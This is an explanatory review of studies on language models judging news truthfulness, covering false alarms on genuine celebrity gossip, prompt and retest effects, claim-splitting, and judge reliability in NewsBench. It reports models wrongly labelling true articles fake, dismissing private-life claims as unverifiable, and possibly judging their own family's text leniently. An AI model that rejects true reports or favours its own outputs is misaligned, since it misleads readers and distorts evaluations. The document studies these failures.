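Catching false articles is of little use if a model also rejects many true ones. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), a study of gender bias in fake news detection, cites evidence that people believe true news less after an AI fact-check wrongly labels it false. The Brandeis experiment could not measure such false alarms on whole articles because all its articles were false. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University measured them in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, which tests whether models wrongly label celebrity gossip as fake more often than other genuine reporting.

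### Gossip and hard news

Lai took genuine articles from GossipCop, an older collection of real and fake entertainment news. Of these, 1,421 were entertainment gossip, such as a report that Katy Perry and Orlando Bloom were on vacation together. Another 379 were hard news, though often still about celebrities, such as a report on the toxicology findings after the musician Prince's death. Four models read each article without search and answered "real" or "fake", with a credibility score and a one-sentence reason:

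| Model | Gossip called fake | Hard news called fake | Gap in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 (6.8 to 13.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 (4.9 to 12.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.2) |

GPT-5.2 rejected about one in five genuine gossip articles, while Claude and Gemini rejected almost none and treated the two genres alike. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 rejected 135 of the same gossip articles. If their errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about 52, so both models are apparently prone to rejecting some of the same articles.

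A program that always answered "real" would raise no false alarms, so the low rates for Claude and Gemini don't prove that they can tell real news from fake. Lai tested only DeepSeek on fake articles, and it identified 51.3% of the 347 as fake.

Given DeepSeek's two rates, about three-quarters of its "fake" verdicts would be right if half of all gossip articles were fake. If only one in ten were fake, about three-quarters of those verdicts would be wrong.

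Lai's prompt also allowed only "real" or "fake" as answers. GPT-4o left many of the Brandeis claims undecided, so some of the false alarms may be cases where a model would have answered "I can't tell" if it could. DeepSeek's credibility scores are consistent with this. They averaged 0.94 out of 1 for the genuine gossip articles, so the ones it called fake must have averaged at least about 0.66, even if every article it called real got the top score. Either DeepSeek called articles fake despite rating them fairly credible, or its score reflected confidence in its verdict.

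### Does the writing style explain the gap?

Gossip differs from hard news in both subject and tone. To test whether tone was the problem, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 genuine gossip articles in a hard-news style and gave both versions to all four models:

| Model | Originals called fake | Rewrites called fake | Changed from fake to real | Changed from real to fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
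| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The false alarms persisted in the rewrites, which suggests that an emotional tone did not cause most of them. GPT-5.2 rejected more rewrites than originals, although a split as uneven as seven to two would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Lai concludes that style alone does not explain the gap.

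Besides changing the style, the rewriting shortened the articles by 40% on average, from 231 words to 139, and removed about half of the names of people, places and organizations. A model that works from memory may need those names to recall the event. In a manual check of ten rewrites, nine preserved the key facts well enough for the comparison.

The rewrites were also machine-written, so a tendency to reject AI prose could have offset any benefit from their neutral tone. DeepSeek, which wrote them, was the only model that did not reject more rewrites than originals. This is consistent with DeepSeek judging its own text more leniently, but the evidence is very weak because there were so few articles.

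*Truth over Tricks* (2025) gives more reason to think that surface features matter. It examines four that fake news detectors can use as shortcuts: sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is. It tests detectors on articles where such a feature no longer has its usual link to the truth. According to Lai, the detectors did much worse on these articles.

In *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025) deliberately made models rely on such features. They collected 92 true news texts from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and 92 fake ones from fact-checking sites. They prompted the models to ignore any knowledge of the events and consider only qualities such as coherence, sources and sensational language.

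All four models caught at least 94.6% of the fake texts, but most also rejected many true ones, even though these were sober reports from well-known news organizations. Llama 3.1 70B accepted more than 90% of the true texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.6%, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 fewer than 40%. The prompt told the models to ignore what they knew, so these rates don't show how they would behave if they could use their knowledge. The models may also have been unable to follow that instruction fully.

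In a second test, Gambarra and colleagues added examples of four types of falsehood and asked the models to label each false passage by type. The share of true texts that the models accepted fell for three of the four, including by about 28 points for Llama and Claude, and rose by about 12 points for GPT-4o. Detailed instructions for finding errors can evidently lead some models to report errors in true texts.

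### Asking the model to consider the claims first

In a pilot with GPT-5.2, Lai found no reliable benefit from telling the model to identify the checkable claims first and judge only those. The instruction corrected none of 33 false alarms and turned three correct verdicts into false alarms. With only 33 cases, the true correction rate could still be as high as 10%.

The result doesn't show whether judging each claim separately would help, because the model still gave a single verdict on the whole article, and the article's genre and tone could have affected that verdict. Naming the claims also doesn't give the model new information about them. Lai studied whole articles partly because splitting them could introduce further variation.

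Another prompt included a reminder that public records, official statements and credible news sources can often confirm celebrity events, and that being personal does not make a topic unverifiable. This corrected only two of GPT-5.2's 33 false alarms. Combining the reminder with the instruction about claims corrected one.

The most successful prompt gave the model the role of a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism. Lai tested it on all 249 gossip articles that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake. Because verdicts can vary between sessions, Lai reran the original neutral prompt in the same session. DeepSeek still called 155 of the articles fake under the neutral prompt, and the expert prompt changed 77 of those verdicts (49.7%) to "real".

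DeepSeek caught 51.3% of the 347 fake articles with the neutral prompt and 53.9% with the expert prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its fewer false alarms therefore did not come from accepting more articles of every kind. The expert prompt did little for GPT-5.2, which corrected three of its 33 false alarms but produced seven new ones.

DeepSeek's improvement may not be due to the expert role, because the prompt also made two other changes. It told the model to judge the article "based solely on its specific claims", and it asked about factual accuracy, whereas the neutral prompt asked whether the news was real or fake. If a model takes "fake" to mean a disreputable kind of article, the change of question could matter more than the role. Testing the three changes separately would show which of them helped.

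### When the same question gets a different answer

DeepSeek changed its verdict on 94 of the 249 articles (37.8%) when Lai repeated the neutral prompt, even though the temperature was 0 both times.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that models used to evaluate answers were not fully consistent at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini changed 2.8% of its verdicts and GPT-4.1-mini 7.9%. The study suggests that this comes from how providers run the models, since tiny rounding differences, or the other requests processed at the same time, can change a close verdict.

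Lai's figure is much higher partly because the retest covered only the 249 articles that DeepSeek had first called fake, so every change was from "fake" to "real". If the 1,172 gossip articles it had accepted had also been retested, some would presumably have changed the other way. If 94 of them had, the false-alarm rate would have stayed at 17.5%, and about 13% of all gossip verdicts would have changed.

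When DeepSeek judged the articles it had wrongly rejected again with the same prompt, 38% of the errors disappeared. A researcher who tested a new prompt only on those articles could therefore mistake this change for an effect of the prompt. Lai avoided this by running the original and expert prompts in the same session and counting only the 155 false alarms that remained.

Even the 49.7% correction rate may be too high. If verdicts vary by chance from run to run, some of the verdicts on the 155 articles would also have changed if Lai had run the neutral prompt a third time. That share would probably be at most 38%, because verdicts should be more stable for articles that DeepSeek rejected twice than for those it rejected once. In the worst case, the expert prompt would account for only about 12 of the 50 percentage points. If the provider had changed something between the two sessions, and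 verdicts within a session were stable, nearly all of the improvement could be due to the expert prompt. Running the neutral prompt twice in the same session would help to separate these possibilities.

The same problem affects the results for GPT-5.2. Its pilot set contained 44 articles, about 15% of its false alarms on gossip. Lai chose DeepSeek's pilot set the same way. If GPT-5.2 had rejected all 44 at first, its verdicts on the 11 it accepted under the neutral prompt in the pilot had already changed once. Some of the "new" false alarms under the other prompts would then be returns to its original verdict.

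Chance changes in verdicts are less likely to explain the gap between gossip and hard news. Over 1,421 articles, changes in both directions largely cancel out, and they would not favor one genre without some other cause. The style test is much more sensitive to chance, because a few unstable verdicts could account for DeepSeek's three corrections and three new errors.

### Uncheckable private lives and distrust of gossip

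To see why the models rejected genuine gossip, Lai examined the reasons given for 85 false alarms, 60 by DeepSeek and 25 by GPT-5.2:

| Pattern in the reason | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Claims about private life treated as impossible to verify | 29 (34%) |
| Entertainment journalism treated as unreliable | 21 (25%) |
| Both | 6 (7%) |
| Other or unclear | 29 (34%) |

The first pattern was most common in stories about relationships, family tensions, injuries and health. Such events often leave no official record, but reporters can confirm them through interviews, representatives or court filings. If a model can't verify a report of a breakup, that justifies declining to judge it, but not calling it fake.

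In the second pattern, the model discounts a story because of the type of journalism it comes from. Gossip outlets do publish inaccurate stories, so some doubt is reasonable, but it is a poor substitute for checking the story. Lai gives the example of TMZ, a celebrity news site that reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

The percentages don't show how common these patterns are in general. One person coded the reasons, and Lai chose half of the DeepSeek cases because the expert prompt had corrected them. The stated reasons also may not have caused the verdicts, since the required answer format put the verdict first. The reminder that celebrity events can be verified targeted the first pattern but hardly helped GPT-5.2. This suggests that the supposed lack of evidence was often not the main cause of the verdicts, or that a one-sentence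 reminder was not enough to overcome it.

Other false alarms occur when a model treats an unusual event as impossible or makes a simple factual mistake. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that rejected a genuine video about a construction accident because it judged the injury, impalement on a steel bar, highly improbable. In another case, the model treated February 29, 2024 as a nonexistent date, although 2024 was a leap year.

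### Old news is an easier test

GossipCop is part of FakeNewsNet, a dataset published in 2020. *LiveFact* warns that current models have probably been trained on such datasets and can reproduce memorized answers. To avoid this, it collects fresh news every month. It also replaces real names with invented ones and checks whether a model's verdicts change, which would suggest that the model was relying on memorized information about the people involved.

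A model could have learned from later coverage that a celebrity couple divorced in 2018, even if it never saw the dataset. The false-alarm rates in Lai's experiment may therefore be lower than they would be for this week's news. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 1.5% of the gossip articles, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 68% of the genuine news passages in Zhang and Stadie's test. The models, questions and texts all differ, so the age of the news can't explain the whole difference, but Claude's low rate on GossipCop doesn't guarantee a low rate on recent news.

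*RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on older material to 48.7% on material from after its training data ended. Saju and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same model was more accurate on newer claims. Neither result shows how often GPT-4o judges genuine news to be fake, because accuracy also depends on how many false items it accepts.

Lai's articles also come from a single English-language collection focused on celebrities, so the rates may not apply to other types of news. People wrote these articles, so it is unclear whether models reject true articles more often when a machine wrote them.

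### True news in a machine's words

In an early experiment, *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) found a strong bias against genuine articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. It studied a different type of system, detectors that learn from labeled examples to sort articles into real and fake. The training examples were real news written by people and fake news written by both people and ChatGPT.

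The detector RoBERTa-Large judged 19.1% of genuine human-written articles from GossipCop to be fake, but 75.8% of genuine paraphrased ones. All ten detectors did much worse on the paraphrases.

An obvious explanation is that every machine-written article in the training examples was fake, so a detector could do well by learning to recognize ChatGPT's style and labeling it fake. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real news to the training examples, the detectors correctly classified 89% to 95% of the genuine paraphrases as real. They also caught more of the fake news written by people.

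A follow-up, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), shows that the bias can be reversed. When all the real news in training was machine-written and all the fake news was human-written, the detectors again seemed to learn whether a person or a machine had written a text, and they did worse on human-written real news and machine-written fake news. But detectors trained only on human-written articles also worked well on machine-written ones, presumably because authorship did not distinguish real from fake news in their training data.

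Later results on paraphrasing show smaller effects. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, used three language models to paraphrase real and fake texts about COVID-19. All 17 detectors did best on the human-written originals. For example, the detector BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.2% on paraphrases by GPT and to 87.7% on those by an older model, Pegasus. Results on short political statements with six possible ratings showed no consistent pattern. Das and Dodge interpret the COVID-19 results as difficulty in detecting fake news, but their scores combine real and fake texts, so real texts misjudged as fake could also account for part of the drop.

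These findings may not apply to chatbots, which aren't trained solely to classify news on a dataset where every machine-written article is fake. A chatbot could still be more likely to judge AI-written articles fake, either because it learned from people's negative comments about AI prose or because it associates the style with invented stories.

*MegaFake* (2024) includes thousands of genuine articles that language models polished or summarized, which could be used to test this. However, it combines its results for human-written and machine-written real news, so it doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate for the machine-written articles. A quality check of several types of text in the dataset, including the supposedly genuine ones, found factual inconsistencies in about 11%. If polishing adds an error to a genuine article, a model that correctly rejects the article is still marked wrong.

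People also misjudge truthful machine-written news as fake. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers correctly judged 75.1% of fake AI-written texts but only 65.8% of truthful ones, so they took about a third of the truthful texts to be fake. Distrust of machines is unlikely to be the main reason, since readers thought humans had written most of the truthful texts.

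## From claim verdicts to an article verdict

In the Brandeis experiment, GPT-4o wrongly rejected only 4 of the 165 true claims from its own stories. Even with so few errors, combining verdicts on single claims can produce the false alarms that models raise when they judge whole articles. An article makes many claims, and under the strict rule a checker that wrongly rejects one of them rejects the article.

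### How small error rates add up

Suppose that every claim in an article is true and that a checker rejects a true claim with probability *f*. It lets one claim through with probability 1 − *f*. If its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one claim makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, it lets all *n* claims through with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Otherwise it rejects at least one:

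probability of rejecting a true article = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

GPT-4o's stories contain about 15 claims on average. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o rejected 2.4% of true claims without search and 14.5% with it. At these rates, it would reject a true 15-claim article about 31% of the time without search and about 90% of the time with it.

GPT-4o also left some true claims undecided, 11% without search and 18% with it. A true article can therefore end up in one of three ways:

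| Result for a true article with 15 claims | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one claim rejected | 30.8% | 90.5% |
| No claim rejected, at least one undecided | 57.5% | 9.2% |
| All 15 claims confirmed | 11.7% | 0.3% |

An editor who printed an article only if GPT-4o confirmed every claim in it would print fewer than one in eight of the true articles without search and almost none of them with search.

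The 31% figure is based on only four wrong verdicts. A 95% confidence interval for *f* gives a range of about 13% to 61% for the share of true articles rejected. To reject no more than one true article in 20, a checker could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 290.

The result also depends on how many claims the article is split into. If the same article yielded 30 claims instead of 15 and the error rate per claim stayed the same, GPT-4o without search would reject it 52% of the time. Simpler claims may be easier to judge, which would offset some of this increase.

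Duplicate claims can also lengthen the list. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that VeriScore sometimes extracts near-duplicates, such as two claims that the same woman was a community leader. Under the strict rule, a duplicate would make no difference to the article's verdict if the checker were perfect, but an imperfect checker could raise a false alarm on it. The added risk is small because the copy will usually get the same verdict as the original.

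### One false claim among fifteen

Now suppose that one of the 15 claims is false. GPT-4o caught 39% of the false claims in the Brandeis experiment without search and 72% with it. If the errors are again independent, the possible results are:

| Result for an article with one false claim | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claim caught | 39% | 72% |
| False claim not caught, but a true claim rejected | 18% | 25% |
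| No claim rejected | 43% | 3% |

Without search, GPT-4o would flag the article 57% of the time. In nearly a third of those cases, it would reject only true claims, so the article verdict would be right even though the model had caught no false claims.

With search, GPT-4o would flag 97% of articles with one false claim, but also 90% of articles with none. If there were equal numbers of each, 52% of the flagged articles would contain an error, barely more than the 50% expected from picking articles at random. Without search, the figure would be 65%. Search therefore makes GPT-4o much worse at distinguishing the two kinds of article, even though it helps the model catch false claims.

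The Brandeis stories are much easier to reject because they contain about 11 false claims each. By the same calculation, GPT-4o without search would flag more than 99% of them. It caught only 77% when it judged its own articles as a whole. Combining claim verdicts looks far better here, but the 99% estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent.

### Errors that come in groups

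Verdicts on claims from the same story tend to agree, so their errors are probably not independent. The table below compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.3 within an article. It uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no results.

| | Independent | Correlation 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True article with 15 claims rejected, without search | 31% | 12% |
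| True article with 15 claims rejected, with search | 90% | 54% |
| At least one of 11 false claims caught, without search | more than 99% | 86% |

The checker makes the same number of mistakes per claim in both columns. When the mistakes are correlated, they fall in fewer articles, so fewer true articles fail, but more false articles pass because the checker catches none of their false claims. If all the verdicts in each article were the same, the article rates would equal the claim rates of 2%, 15% and 39%. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, since the published totals don't show how closely GPT-4o's verdicts within a story agree.

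### Four chatbots answering questions about the news

Real errors add up in the same way as a checker's mistakes. Wilde and colleagues, at the evaluation organization Forum AI, gave four leading models 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Nearly half of the prompts came from sites where people discuss politics, such as Reddit. The models could search the web and were told to be accurate and concise and to say when they were uncertain. Their answers are not news articles, but they contain a similar number of claims.

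A system then extracted the claims and judged each one, and answers passed or failed by the strict rule. The last column applies the formula to the average number of claims and the false-claim rate:

| Model | Claims per answer | False-claim rate | Answers with a false claim | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30% |
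| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50% |

With a false-claim rate of about 4%, four out of ten answers contain an error. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Claude has a higher false-claim rate than Grok, but slightly fewer of its answers contain an error.

Much of the gap between Gemini and Grok arises because Grok makes more claims per answer. According to the formula, if Grok kept its error rate per claim but made only as many claims per answer as Gemini, about 34% of its answers would contain an error instead of 50%. A model can therefore improve its score under the strict rule by making fewer claims, even if those claims are no more reliable.

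The formula's result is too high for all four models, and one likely reason is that errors cluster in the same answers. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the announcement of the results, describes an answer in which Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. The American broadcaster NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Confusing the two names made two attributions false but caused only one answer to fail.

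The other likely reason is that answers vary in length. Suppose half of a model's answers contain 4 claims and half contain 30, and 4.3% of the claims in each group are false. The short answers would contain an error 16% of the time and the long ones 73%, or 45% on average. If every answer had 17 claims, the figure would be 53%. The extra claims in a long answer often add errors to an answer that already has one, so long answers raise the average less than short answers lower it.

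The false-claim rate also depends on how each answer is weighted. Wilde and colleagues calculate the percentage of false claims in each answer and then average these percentages, so one false claim counts for more in a short answer than in a long one. The published averages are not enough to tell how much each of these factors contributes.

Improvements can look different on the two measures too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but that its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI used prompts on which users had flagged factual errors, so many responses probably contained several errors, and removing one would not make such a response error-free. If the responses were equally long and the errors independent, the two percentages would be consistent with the share of responses containing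 an error falling from about 79% to about 65%. Longer responses from the newer model could also explain part of the difference.

### A judge that rejects too much

All the NewsBench figures depend on the model that judged the claims. Its input for each claim included the prompt, the whole answer and its date. This context avoids mistakes like GPT-4o's with the "first" shark attack. But if the judge misreads an answer, it may make the same mistake on several of that answer's claims.

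In the test on expert-labeled claims, the judge had an F1 score of 0.69. The published averages imply that it rejected about 77% of the claims the experts called false and about 27% of those they called true. About half of the claims it rejected, or slightly fewer, were ones the experts had called false.

The judge can't have rejected true claims this often in the main evaluation. If it had, about 99% of GPT-5.5's answers would have failed, but only 8.9% did. The claims in the test were presumably much harder than most claims in the answers.

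Even a much lower rate of false alarms could distort the results. A judge that wrongly rejected 1% of true claims would fail 16% of answers made up of 17 true claims. So few of GPT-5.5's answers failed that false alarms could account for most of the failures.

Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and other experts had accepted. In 60% of these cases, they found the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of all the judge's rejections were correct or defensible.

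This percentage is probably somewhat high for the test claims. It implies that experts had agreed with about 62% of the rejections before the review, compared with about half in the test. At the test's rate of agreement, it would be just under 80%. Even when a rejection is "defensible", it may be equally defensible to call the claim true. Because the fact-checkers reviewed only rejections, they could find cases where the judge was better than its score suggested, but not false claims that both the judge and the experts had accepted.

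Forum AI reports 86% agreement between the judges and its experts. In the test, the judge agreed with the experts on 74% of factual claims, so the 86% can't be the figure for those claims. It may be the figure for NewsBench as a whole, which also rates political neutrality and the quality of sources.

VeriScore's checker shows a similar pattern. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims from biographies and answers to general questions. On the claims where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The strict rule works poorly with such a checker because it fails an article for a single "unsupported" verdict, the less reliable of the two.

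### Does the judge favor GPT-5.5?

The NewsBench judge, built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, rated GPT-5.5 by far the most accurate of the four models. Some models are lenient towards their own text or that of related models, so the judge may have favoured GPT-5.5. Wilde and colleagues do not test for this bias.

The bias would have to be large to explain the whole result. If GPT-5.5's claims were false as often as Gemini's, the judge would have to miss nearly three-quarters of the false claims in GPT-5.5's answers that it would have caught in Gemini's. That seems unlikely for a judge that can look things up. But a smaller bias could still exaggerate GPT-5.5's lead, for instance if the writer and the judge relied on the same inaccurate web page.

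Wilde and colleagues could check this with labels they already have. The test claims come from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models, so they could compare how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects claims from each family. With about 300 claims, a fifth of them false, each family would have only about 15 false ones, so the comparison would reveal only a large bias. Having a model from another company judge the same 12,500 answers would be more informative, though more expensive.

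A test with fixed answers needs no such judge. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on BBC News reports from the same day. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.6% and Grok 4 reached 95.0%. Grok came last in NewsBench, but this contrast is weak evidence about the judge, because the Grok versions differ and choosing the right answer from a list is a different task from writing 19 claims without an error.

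### When experts disagree about a claim

Experts often disagreed about individual NewsBench claims. Wilde and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For factual claims, alpha was only 0.39 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51). About a fifth of these claims were false, so two experts gave the same label to roughly 80% of them.

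The instructions told the experts to call a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and to call doubtful claims true. Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply this standard rather than about the facts. One claim, for example, was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who knew of the same government statements could disagree about whether those statements justified "most".

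*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes Forum AI's general method and its targets, an alpha of at least 0.67 and an F1 score above 0.70. Results for factual claims fall well short of the alpha target and just short of the F1 target, with an F1 of 0.69. (F1 is 0.75 if true claims count for more because there are more of them.) Goldfarb and colleagues describe the work on factual accuracy as less advanced than the rest. Experts agreed much better on whether an answer was politically neutral, with an alpha of 0.72. The neutrality raters followed a detailed flowchart for each type of prompt, which may explain why they agreed more, even though facts are supposed to be less contentious.

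People can disagree even when they look at the same evidence. The two annotators in the study by Amatya and colleagues saw the same search results for each claim, and they agreed on whether the results supported it in 78% of cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50.

Some claims have no single right label. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document. They judged 6.7% of the examples mislabeled and 9.1% ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the label depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In others, the document had 1000.3 where the statement had 1000, or the document left out a person's full name. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck's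 model from second to fifth place among nine models.

Seo and colleagues inspected only examples where a model had disagreed with the label, so the real shares may be higher. If 9.1% of the claims in news articles were also ambiguous, independently of one another, 76% of articles with 15 claims would contain at least one ambiguous claim. Under the strict rule, the correct verdict on an otherwise accurate article would then depend on how someone read its ambiguous claims.

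Experts can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics in their own fields. They hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and four-fifths of these hidden claims were unsupported. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of them correctly, whereas rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 80%. The specialists apparently accepted many unsupported claims, the opposite of the NewsBench judge's tendency.

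The specialists then reviewed verdicts by increasingly capable AI systems, which had to back any challenge to an existing label with evidence. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Checking a research report is harder than checking most news, but the result suggests that a judge's disagreements with experts are worth rechecking before they are counted as the judge's errors.

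A looser rule can keep trivial or disputable errors from failing a whole text. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, counts only responses with at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses contained a major error. With about 7.5 claims per response and independent errors, the strict rule would have failed about 29% of responses. The looser rule is closer to what most readers care about, but experts who can't agree on "most states" may also disagree about which errors are major.

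## The same text judged whole and in parts

A direct way to test whether splitting helps is to give one checker the same text twice, first whole and then as separate claims. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) did this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* with chatbots' answers to questions. The answers are not news, and the checkers had not written them. But they include both accurate and inaccurate answers, so the tests can measure both false alarms and misses, which was not possible with the Brandeis articles.

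### One procedure with and without splitting

In the split version, GPT-4o-mini divides an answer into claims, and a Google search for each claim returns up to ten results. A checker then scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how well the results support it. The answer counts as supported if the combined score is above 0.5. In the unsplit version, the search engine and the checker both receive the whole answer. The two versions therefore also use different evidence, since a search for a whole answer finds different pages from a search for one claim.

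The strict rule would amount to using the lowest score. Hu and colleagues avoid it because one mistaken low score would then fail an accurate text. They use the harmonic mean instead:

combined score = number of claims ÷ sum of (1 ÷ score) over all claims

Low scores reduce the harmonic mean more than they reduce an ordinary average. Suppose a checker gives the seven true claims in the match report 0.9 each and the wrong date 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.80, but the harmonic mean is 0.45, so the report fails. If the date gets 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.63 and the report passes despite the error. A single low score also matters less in a longer text. With fourteen true claims at 0.9 and a false one at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.59, which is a pass.

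Hu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates on accurate texts and on inaccurate texts. A checker that gives every text the same verdict scores 50, whatever the proportion of accurate texts. They also report F1 for the verdict "supported", and this score does depend on that proportion.

### Different errors, similar scores

The shorter answers come from FELM, a set of 184 ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions, 99 of them accurate. Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with the weaker MiniCheck, a small model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. The error rates below follow from their published figures:

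| Checker and version | Claims per answer | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole answer | 1 | 21% | 48% | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore's splitting | 5.1 | 31% | 34% | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FActScore's splitting | 8.7 | 53% | 32% | 57.9 |
| MiniCheck, whole answer | 1 | 62% | 25% | 56.8 |
| MiniCheck, VeriScore's splitting | 5.1 | 23% | 59% | 59.0 |
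| MiniCheck, FActScore's splitting | 8.7 | 19% | 68% | 56.3 |

Splitting answers into claims with VeriScore raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy by two points, but the number of answers it judged correctly rose only from 122 to 124. With FActScore, which splits answers more finely, it judged 105 correctly. The two methods caught almost the same share of inaccurate answers, so FActScore's extra claims mainly produced false alarms.

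Splitting answers into claims made GPT-4o-mini stricter and MiniCheck more lenient, probably partly because of how each checker reads the search results. MiniCheck scores a claim against each result separately and keeps the highest score. A whole answer can pass only if a single result supports all of it, whereas separate claims can be supported by different results. GPT-4o-mini reads the results together. If its scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, as language models' probabilities often are, one rejected claim can fail the whole answer even though the claims' scores are combined with a harmonic mean.

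MiniCheck's F1 rose from 48.1 on whole answers to between 67.5 and 68.1 when the answers were split into parts, but a program that labeled every answer "supported" would score 70.0. Most of the gain came from accepting more answers, both accurate and inaccurate.

The second set, BingChat, is closer in length to a news story. It contains 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, on average about five times as long as those in FELM:

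| Checker and version | Claims per answer | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole answer | 1 | 16% | 74% | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore's splitting | 23.2 | 49% | 43% | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FActScore's splitting | 57.6 | 83% | 18% | 49.6 |
| MiniCheck, whole answer | 1 | 77% | 19% | 52.2 |
| MiniCheck, VeriScore's splitting | 23.2 | 25% | 61% | 56.9 |
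| MiniCheck, FActScore's splitting | 57.6 | 13% | 86% | 50.7 |

None of these versions is much better than chance, and choosing between them means trading one kind of error for another. GPT-4o-mini accepted three-quarters of the inaccurate answers when it judged them whole, and rejected five-sixths of the accurate ones when they were split most finely.

Some of the false alarms come from how the answers were labeled. An answer in BingChat counts as supported unless annotators found a claim in it that the evidence refuted, so it can still count as supported if it contains claims they could neither confirm nor refute. GPT-4o-mini had to call each claim supported or unsupported, so more claims gave it more chances to reject an answer because of one that annotators had left unsettled.

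### Four ways to split badly

Hu and colleagues examined cases where the checker judged the whole text correctly but went wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of splitting error. The last example below is theirs, and the others are invented:

| Error | Original sentence | Claims after splitting | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost context | The city closed the bridge because inspectors had found cracks. | The city closed the bridge. Inspectors found cracks in the bridge. | Nobody checks whether the cracks were the reason. |
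| Ambiguity | The mayor met the nurses' union and rejected its offer. | She rejected its offer. | A search can't find out who rejected what. |
| Over-splitting | A storm closed the airport on Monday. | There was a storm. There is an airport. The airport closed. It closed on Monday. | Trivial claims add searches and chances for error. |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank. | Ferdinand Marcos did not found the World Bank. José Rizal did not found the World Bank. | The claims are true, but the sentence is false. |

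If splitting a sentence into claims changes its meaning, an error can be missed even when the checker makes no mistakes. In the last example, the model corrected the false sentence while splitting it, so a perfect checker would confirm both claims and the sentence would pass.

GPT-4o classified the splitting errors in the full test sets, and its labels matched a human's in 83 of 100 sampled cases. FActScore's errors were mostly over-splitting, while VeriScore's were more often omissions. For example, in an answer about the Russian Su-57 fighter, VeriScore left out the statements about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

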